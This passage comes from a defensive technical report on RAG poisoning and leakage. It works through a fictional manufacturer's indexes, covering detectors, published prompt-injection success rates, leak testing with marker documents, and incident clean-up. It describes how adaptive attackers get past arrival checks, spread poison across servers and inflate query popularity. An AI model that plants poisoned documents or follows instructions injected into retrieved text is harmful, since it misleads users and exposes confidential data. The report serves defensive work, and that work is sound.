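This evidence does not fully support the paper's conclusion that checks on arrival are a dead end against coordinated poisoning. One classifier found no difference between attacks and genuine uploads, but a better one might. The result also depended on which genuine uploads were used for comparison. The classifier perfectly distinguished the attacks from real niche topics in their natural positions. It failed only when the researchers moved genuine uploads to the same region of the embedding space as the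 attacks, reasoning that an honest person's unusual material would land there. How often that happens in companies is unknown and may vary by industry.

Raji's result and the 4.2% are compatible because Raji's three documents weren't designed to avoid the detector. Pathak and Sharma's simplest check, for bursts of near-identical documents, likewise caught every attack that wasn't disguised. When the attacker adapted, their combined checks still limited the poison to an average of 4.5 of the ten places, or 7.8 in a second collection of general web text. Checks on arrival are worth having against careless attackers and against broad poison, meaning single documents written to match many questions. A careful attacker has to plant separate documents for each question, which at least makes it more work to affect many questions.

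Before it sets the threshold, a company should work out how many false alarms its staff would have to review. If the manufacturer adds 5,000 documents a month, flagging 1% of the genuine ones gives someone 50 to read. One employee can manage that, but may miss the poisoned documents when reading them one at a time, because the attacker intends each to look ordinary on its own.

Filters that look for unnatural writing do little to stop poisoning. Pathak and Sharma's false documents were fluent, and such a filter flagged none of them. Chang and colleagues tested three defenses: a similar filter, rewording the user's question, and masking random words in the documents. Each failed once the attacker prepared for it.

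### Watching which questions retrieve new documents

When a document arrives, the system doesn't yet know which questions will retrieve it. A genuine upload about a new product is soon retrieved for many different questions, while a set of documents planted for one question is retrieved for almost nothing else.

Pathak and Sharma built a detector on this difference. It flags a question when recently added documents dominate the results and few other questions retrieve those documents. In a test on 300 attacks mixed with 300 genuine new uploads, it caught every attack with 1% false alarms. They acknowledge that it works less well when many people already ask the targeted question, when the poison has been in the index for a long time, or when someone can submit enough questions to make the planted documents look popular.

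The detector also needs many questions to learn from, and separation leaves fewer for each index. The manufacturer's restricted store has perhaps a dozen users. A genuine new paper on the merger might be retrieved by only one director's question, which is the same pattern an attack produces. In a store that small, a person can review every new document instead, so the detector is better suited to the supplier and internal indexes.

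Separate indexes could create a second gap. Pathak and Sharma showed that when a database is spread over several servers and each checks only the documents it receives, an attacker who puts one document on each server goes undetected. A search covers all the servers, so the documents appear together in the results. An attacker who spread poison across the manufacturer's indexes would gain less if the system answers from one index at a time, because it would retrieve only one of the documents. If the system merges results, the manufacturer needs a single detector that monitors what arrives in every index.

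Defences that combine several passages, such as RobustRAG, can't help when poison fills the whole prompt, as Pathak and Sharma's ten documents did. Signatures rely on information outside the text, so they avoid the limit that Pathak and Sharma proved. However, signatures don't stop insiders.

### Does keyword search help?

Dell's pipeline combines embedding search with keyword search. This might provide some defence if a planted text has to rank well in both, since the strange wording that raises it in an embedding search may not help it in a keyword search.

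The evidence so far gives little support for relying on combined search methods. Pereira and colleagues tested the methods separately, and keyword search did worst. Compared with keyword search, the attack success rate was 7.3 percentage points lower with embedding search and 14.3 points lower with a method that follows links between documents. The false passages in their test repeated the words of the question, which helps them rank high in keyword search, so a different attack might reverse the order. But repeating the question is about the easiest thing an attacker can do, and it tends to raise a passage in both keyword and embedding rankings.

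Neither Chang and colleagues nor Pathak and Sharma tested a combined search, and both papers list it as an open question. A company that already uses one to improve its answers has no reason to stop, but it should assume that a patient attacker can get a poisoned document ranked highly in both rankings until someone shows otherwise.

### What better models change

Model makers have made planted instructions much less effective. OpenAI and Anthropic publish success rates for this kind of attack, called indirect prompt injection, in their system cards, the safety reports released with new models. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* gives the rates for three versions of GPT-5.6 after an August 2026 update. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* gives Anthropic's results on a test by the security firm Gray Swan.

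| Model | What the rate measures | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Average over OpenAI's indirect attacks | 3.77% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | The same | 3.32% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | The same | 2.94% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Attacker succeeds within 15 attempts | 5.5% |
| Claude Fable 5 | The same | 2.8% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | The same | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | The same | 2.0% |

Opus 5 also resisted every attack in 129 scenarios in which it operated a web browser. In a September 2026 system card, Anthropic describes Claude Mythos 5.1 as its most robust model yet on the external test of indirect injection, which suggests that fewer than 2% of attacks succeed. OpenAI published its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) the same month, and Anthropic announced its next versions in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) in November.

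The two companies' figures can't be compared, since one counts single attempts and the other a series of 15. TechRepublic also cautions that OpenAI's percentages aren't the probability of a breach in real use. As a rough estimate, if each of the 40 exposed prompts a month in the manufacturer's mixed index were an independent attempt with a 3.77% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in a month would be 1 − 0.9623⁴⁰, or nearly 80%. At Opus 5's rate of 2.0% per 15 attempts, it would be about 5%.

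Both results probably overstate the risk from one fixed text, because an instruction that fails once against a model will probably fail again. Both also depend on the attacker being as skilled as the testers. The estimate varies from 5% to 80% depending on the model and the way of counting.

For planted instructions, the expected number of successful attacks on sensitive prompts is roughly the number of those prompts exposed to the instructions multiplied by the attack success rate. Cutting exposure from 40 prompts to two therefore helps as much as cutting the success rate to one-twentieth. Separation prevents fewer incidents with a model that resists 98% of attacks than it would with GPT-4o, so a company without highly sensitive data might reasonably decide that the extra indexes aren't worth the work. A company with merger plans to protect would still want exposure near zero, because that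 protects it even if it changes models.

These tests don't measure whether a model accepts a false data sheet as true. The best available figures on false statements come from small or older models, so the newest ones may do better when they have something to compare. Raji suggested that a model that reasons step by step might detect the conflict between the two revenue figures before answering, but hadn't tested this. It could help only if the genuine document reaches the prompt, which won't happen if poisoned documents fill every retrieval slot or the supplier index holds nothing else on the subject.

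## Measuring the blast radius, testing the boundary and cleaning up

The number of prompts that poisoned text gets into depends on the retrieval system, and a designer can estimate it before building anything. The model's susceptibility to that text depends largely on the company that trained it.

### Reach and exposure in four designs

Suppose the fictional manufacturer opens its assistant to all its factories, and usage grows from 20,000 questions a month to 10,000 a day. Each day, 3,000 questions need only public documents, 5,000 need only internal ones, and 1,800 need only confidential or restricted ones. The other 200 need both public and confidential documents. An attacker then poisons one document in the public class, such as Norvik's data sheet.

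The calculation needs three assumptions:

- Whenever the system searches the index that holds the poisoned document, it retrieves that document for 1% of questions of every kind.
- A prompt holds confidential or restricted text if the question needs it, and otherwise doesn't.
- If the system routes questions to particular indexes, it always chooses correctly.

With a mixed index, every question searches the index that holds the poisoned document, so the reach is 1% of 10,000, or 100 answers a day. Of the 10,000 questions, 2,000 need confidential or restricted text, so the exposure is 1% of 2,000, or 20 answers a day. Searching separate indexes and merging the results produces the same prompts and therefore the same figures.

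With routing, the system searches the public index only for the 3,200 questions that need public text. The reach falls to 32 answers, and the exposure falls to 2, which is 1% of the 200 questions that need both kinds of document. If the system also reads public and confidential text in separate model calls, the poison still affects 32 answers, but it never shares a prompt with confidential text. This assumes that the calls return only fixed fields, since a free-text summary would bring the exposure back to 2.

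Now suppose the router can't classify 5% of questions and searches every index for them. Those questions behave as they would in a mixed index:

reach = 0.95 × 32 + 0.05 × 100 = 35.4

exposure = 0.95 × 2 + 0.05 × 20 = 2.9

| Design | Reach per day | Exposure per day | Reach with 5% routing errors | Exposure with 5% routing errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed index | 100 | 20 | No router | No router |
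| Separate indexes, all searched and merged | 100 | 20 | No router | No router |
| Routed searches | 32 | 2 | 35.4 | 2.9 |
| Routed searches, separate model calls | 32 | 0 | 35.4 | 0, or 1 if the fallback uses one prompt |

An error rate of 5% therefore raises the exposure of the routed design by 45%. Sending a question to a wrong index does less damage than searching every index. If the router sent 5% of the single-class questions to a random wrong index, the reach would be 32.2 and the exposure would stay at 2. But 490 people a day would get answers from the wrong documents, so a router that can't classify a question should probably ask the user.

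The flat 1% retrieval rate is the weakest assumption. Norvik's data sheet matches questions about Norvik, which are probably common among the 200 that need both a public document and a contract. If the search retrieved it for 10% of those 200 and 1% of the rest, the exposure would be 38 in the mixed index and 20 with routing. Routing would then cut exposure by about half, rather than the nine-tenths shown in the table. Separate model calls would still cut it to zero, so they are most valuable against an attacker who targets a particular subject.

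The retrieval rate may also rise after separation, because a weak poisoned document has fewer good documents to outrank. The routed design would have a greater reach than the mixed index only if the rate rose from 1% to more than 3.1%.

To replace these assumptions with measurements, the firm needs a log of the chunks in each model call, with both labels for each chunk. *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025), from the industry coalition CoSAI, includes retrieved documents and a session identifier among the items to log. With this log, the firm can pick the ten supplier documents that appear in the most prompts and count how often each appeared beside confidential text. An attacker would want to write documents like those ten, so they give a more cautious estimate than an average document would.

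### Testing with marker documents

The calculation applies to a system that works as designed. Testers can check whether the system does so by planting harmless documents that contain invented facts and seeing where those facts appear.

1. **Write markers for every class and every index.** A marker might state that the fictional Larkmoor press uses casting code QV-7719. It needs enough ordinary text on its own subject for a search to find it. In *Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026), each secret had a unique code and its own distinctive prose, and the testers used the prose as the search query. *AgentSecBench* (2026) adds a paired control without the marker, which helps to rule out the model having learned the fact in training.
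2. **Ask about every marker from an account at each clearance.** The *Governed Shared Memory* test had 24 agents and eight secrets, which makes 192 combinations, and compared each result with a list of what that agent should see. The testers should log in as ordinary users, because an administrator's account may bypass the rules.
3. **Check the retrieved chunks before the answers.** A model can receive a forbidden chunk and not mention it. In *Mind the Hook* (2026), an attacker recovered only 53 of 150 planted markers from a system with no defence at all. A tester who read only the answers would have missed the other 97.
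4. **Vary the questions.** Liu and colleagues cite a confidentiality filter that caught only about 74% of what it should have when users left out the project's name. Some tests should also use follow-up questions, which few researchers do. Of the 118 defence papers in their survey, 51 allowed the attacker one question and only 11 allowed several questions that adapted to the answers.
5. **Test write trust separately.** Permission tests don't cover it, so a tester should also ask a contract question from the purchasing manager's account and confirm that no supplier marker is in the prompt. Another test should use the supplier job's credential to try to write to the contracts index.
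6. **Repeat the tests after permissions change.** The tester removes an account's access to a marker, then asks about it every few seconds until it disappears. Many test programs wait for the database to catch up before they check, but here the length of the delay is the result. *ConfusedPilot* measured delays of up to about three minutes.

Each test also needs a control in which the leak is expected. Arceo and Narsing (2026), in *Securing the Agent*, created three fictional departments with 100 documents each and asked 300 questions from one department about another's documents. Without access checks, 98–100% of the questions returned at least one forbidden chunk, and with the checks on, none did. The first result makes the second convincing because it shows that the questions could find the documents.

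Testing permitted questions matters as much as testing forbidden ones, because a test that counts only leaks would miss a failure to find permitted chunks. In a separate test, Arceo and Narsing filtered results after the search. No forbidden chunk got through, but as the collection grew from 100 chunks to 50,000, the share of the five best permitted chunks that the system found fell from 100% to 0.2%.

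### Breaking the safeguards on purpose

Markers show whether the safeguards work today. To learn what happens when one fails, testers should break the safeguards one at a time in a copy of the system.

| Fault to introduce | Result to look for |
|---|---|
| Remove the metadata filter from one query | An error, or no results |
| Name no partition in a query | An error, not a search of every partition |
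| Blank out a marker's sensitivity label, then its trust label | The loading job holds the document back |
| Use one index's credential on another | The database refuses |
| Stop the router | The assistant asks the user or declines, and does not search everything |
| Call the database directly, without the assistant | The same restrictions apply |
| Ask a permitted user's question again from an account without access | The cache does not return the first user's answer |

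The direct call matters because a check in the user's application is easy to skip. Arceo and Narsing found no leaks when the application requested a filtered search, but a compromised application could call the unfiltered search instead. They therefore recommend running the checks on the server.

Several faults in the table will cause leaks in a system that uses only metadata filters. The design can still be acceptable, but the firm has to prevent these faults by other means, such as an automatic check that every query includes its filter.

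### How many trials support a claim of "no leaks"

If the true leak rate is p, the chance of seeing no leaks in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. That chance falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. So after n trials without a leak, the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for the leak rate is about 3/n. This approximation, known as the rule of three, is good when n is above 30.

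| Trials with no leaks | Highest leak rate consistent with them | Leaks per day if it applied to all 10,000 questions |
|---|---|---|
| 90 | 3.3% | 333 |
| 300 | 1% | 100 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1 |

Arceo and Narsing's 300 questions therefore rule out a leak rate much above 1%. They also tried 90 prompt injections and again found no leaks, but that result on its own is consistent with a rate of up to 3.3%. Their stronger argument is that the database never returns a forbidden document, whatever the prompt says. That argument depends on correct labels, and Liu and colleagues found that claims of zero leakage almost always depend on a similar assumption. They had serious concerns about 72 of the 118 papers because these gave single figures with no measure of uncertainty.

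*Beyond Similarity Search* shows how easily a small test can miss a real fault. Its simulated bug in an application's filter leaked on 2 of 1,000 queries. At that rate, a tester who ran 300 queries would see no leaks 55% of the time. The alternative, filtering inside the database, had no leaks in 1,000 queries, but a system with the same 0.2% fault would also show no leaks in a test that size about 14% of the time. The counts alone therefore don't show which design is safer, and the reason to prefer filtering inside the database is again how the database works.

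The trials must also differ from one another. If a programmer left the filter out of the nightly report, 3,000 questions typed into the chat window would never reveal it. The manufacturer has 12 places that query the indexes, four clearance levels and five storage locations, which make 240 combinations. Asking 13 questions for each would make 3,120 trials. Checking only the retrieved chunks keeps the trials fast, since the language model doesn't have to generate an answer. A filtered search took about 0.29 seconds on Arceo and Narsing's test server, so even 30,000 would take under two and a half hours.

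If one trial leaks, the upper limit rises to about 4.7/n. The firm should fix the cause and restart the count, because the earlier trials tested the system before the fix.

The rule of three covers only questions like the ones in the test, whereas an attacker looks for unusual ones and needs only one that leaks. Feng and Stiller (2026), in *Checking Leakage Witnesses versus Certifying Bounded Non-Leakage*, planted secrets in language models and ran every prompt in sets of 4,096. In 30 cases, at least one prompt revealed the secret. Testing 256 prompts chosen at random would have missed every leak in about 41% of those cases. By the rule of three, 256 clean trials still allow a leak rate as high as 1.2%, or 48 of the 4,096 prompts.

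Those secrets were in the models, not in an index, so the 41% doesn't transfer to RAG. The experiment does show why a company should test with deliberate attacks as well as random questions. In one of 48 cases, running prompts in batches also gave a different verdict from running them singly, so testers should use the same settings as the live system.

### Responding to a poisoned source

Suppose a buyer reports that the assistant keeps giving a false statement about Norvik's payment terms. CoSAI's framework and guidance from the CSC, the Isle of Man government's cyber security centre, cover most of what the firm should do next. Adapted to separate indexes, the response has six steps:

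1. **Stop ingestion.** An administrator switches off the job that loads the source and revokes its credential. Otherwise the next update could put the poison back.
2. **Take the index offline.** The administrator blocks searches of the supplier index but leaves its files alone. CoSAI advises making copies before containment, because a hasty clean-up can destroy evidence. Blocking searches destroys nothing, so it can come first, with copies of the index, prompts and answers straight afterwards. The raw answers matter because the model may not produce the same ones again. The firm should switch off its answer caches now too, or they will go on repeating the false statement.
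3. **Trace the chunks and everything derived from them.** The firm lists all the text that came from the same author, credential or upload, then looks for summaries and saved answers based on it.
4. **Rebuild the index.** The firm reloads it from sources it still trusts, or restores a backup from before the attack and adds the newer documents after checking them.
5. **Clear the caches.** This covers saved answers, saved search results, conversation memory and any copies of the index on other servers.
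6. **Review the affected answers.** The log identifies every answer whose prompt held a poisoned chunk. The firm starts with the ones that also held confidential text and tells the people who received them. The CSC's questions are useful here: which documents did the assistant open, which tools did it call, and did it send data outside?

Under CoSAI's narrower sample procedure, the firm removes the suspicious item from the index, has people review it, and then rebuilds the index. This keeps the rest of the index in service, but it is safe only if the firm has found all the poisoned items. Pathak and Sharma's attack planted ten documents for each question, so finding one is a reason to expect others.

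*Traceback of Poisoning Attacks to Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) describes RAGForensics, a system for finding poisoned texts. It starts from a question that got a wrong answer, retrieves the most relevant texts and identifies the ones responsible. It then repeats the search until no poisoned text remains among the top results. This avoids examining the whole collection, which would be slow and would flag many clean documents. But it works only for questions that somebody has reported, so the firm still needs the list from step 3 to find poisoned texts aimed at other questions.

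Before the index goes back into service, testers should ask the original question again and repeat the attack with a harmless marker. Both guides recommend restoring service gradually. If personal data leaked, the firm may have to notify regulators within a fixed time. CoSAI advises involving lawyers because the rules differ between countries and industries.

### Does deleted text stay searchable?

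Deletion from the database itself seems reliable. In *Ghost Echoes*, Mukkuzhi, Uwayisenga and colleagues (2026) deleted records from five vector database systems in 270 trials. They waited two to five seconds on the hosted services, then repeated a search that had ranked the record first. The deleted record never appeared in the top 40 results.

They also argue that deleted records leave an "echo", because deleting a target changed the top five results more than deleting a similar record did. But only the target was in the top five, and removing a top result always brings in a replacement, so some of this change would happen even if the deletion left no trace. A firm removing poisoned records wants that change. A better test would compare the index after the deletion with one that had never held the record.

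The greater danger is that a deletion never reaches the search index. Eric (2026) demonstrated this in *資料投毒與知識庫污染*, an article on poisoned knowledge bases, with a refund policy altered from 30 days to 180. Eric withdrew the false version from the register of approved documents but did not rebuild the index. All five test queries still retrieved the 180-day version, and none did after a rebuild. The test had only 20 runs and no vector database, and Eric built the system so that withdrawal didn't trigger an update, so it illustrates the fault but doesn't show how common it is. In a real system, a failed update job or a blocked queue could have the same effect.

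A deleted record can also survive on disk. In *Ghost Vectors*, Chakraborttii, García Alvarado and colleagues (2026) deleted 500 of 5,000 records from ChromaDB, a vector database. Searches no longer returned them, but the researchers recovered all 500 embeddings from the index file. With embedding inversion, they recovered about a quarter of the personal names from a separate set of 98 deleted biographies. The same method recovered almost nothing from real hospital notes.

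Poison left on disk does no harm unless somebody restores the file, so the firm should mark backups from the poisoned period as unsafe. But if an employee had put a merger plan in the supplier index by mistake, anyone who copied the old file could still recover part of the plan. Chakraborttii and colleagues suggest encrypting the embeddings and destroying the key on deletion, which cut recovery to zero in their tests. However, ordinary deletion from the small database that held the key could leave the key recoverable.

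### Comparing the work

Suppose the poison was active for 14 days before the buyer reported it. The table compares a mixed index with routed searches and separate model calls, using the figures from the blast-radius calculation.

| Task | Mixed index | Separate indexes |
|---|---|---|
| Questions per day affected while the index is offline | 10,000 | 3,200 |
| Chunks to check or reload | Up to 1,000,000 | 400,000 |
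| Answers to review | 1,400 | 448 |
| Answers to review first, because the prompt held sensitive text | 280 | 0 |
| Review time at five minutes per answer | 117 hours | 37 hours |

The first two rows show the worst case for the mixed index, in which the firm can no longer trust its labels. If the labels are sound, the firm can filter out the public class, keep answering the other questions and reload only the 400,000 public chunks.

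Derived text can take equally long to trace in either design. If an engineer saved an answer about Norvik's payment terms as an internal document, the firm has to find that document in the internal index. Separate credentials don't help with the search, but labels on derived text do if the assistant applied them when the engineer saved the file.

CoSAI recommends discussing a mock incident every quarter and practising the technical steps. The manufacturer could plant a marker in the supplier index without telling the people who run it, report it as a false statement, and time how long they take to remove it from every search, cache and saved document.
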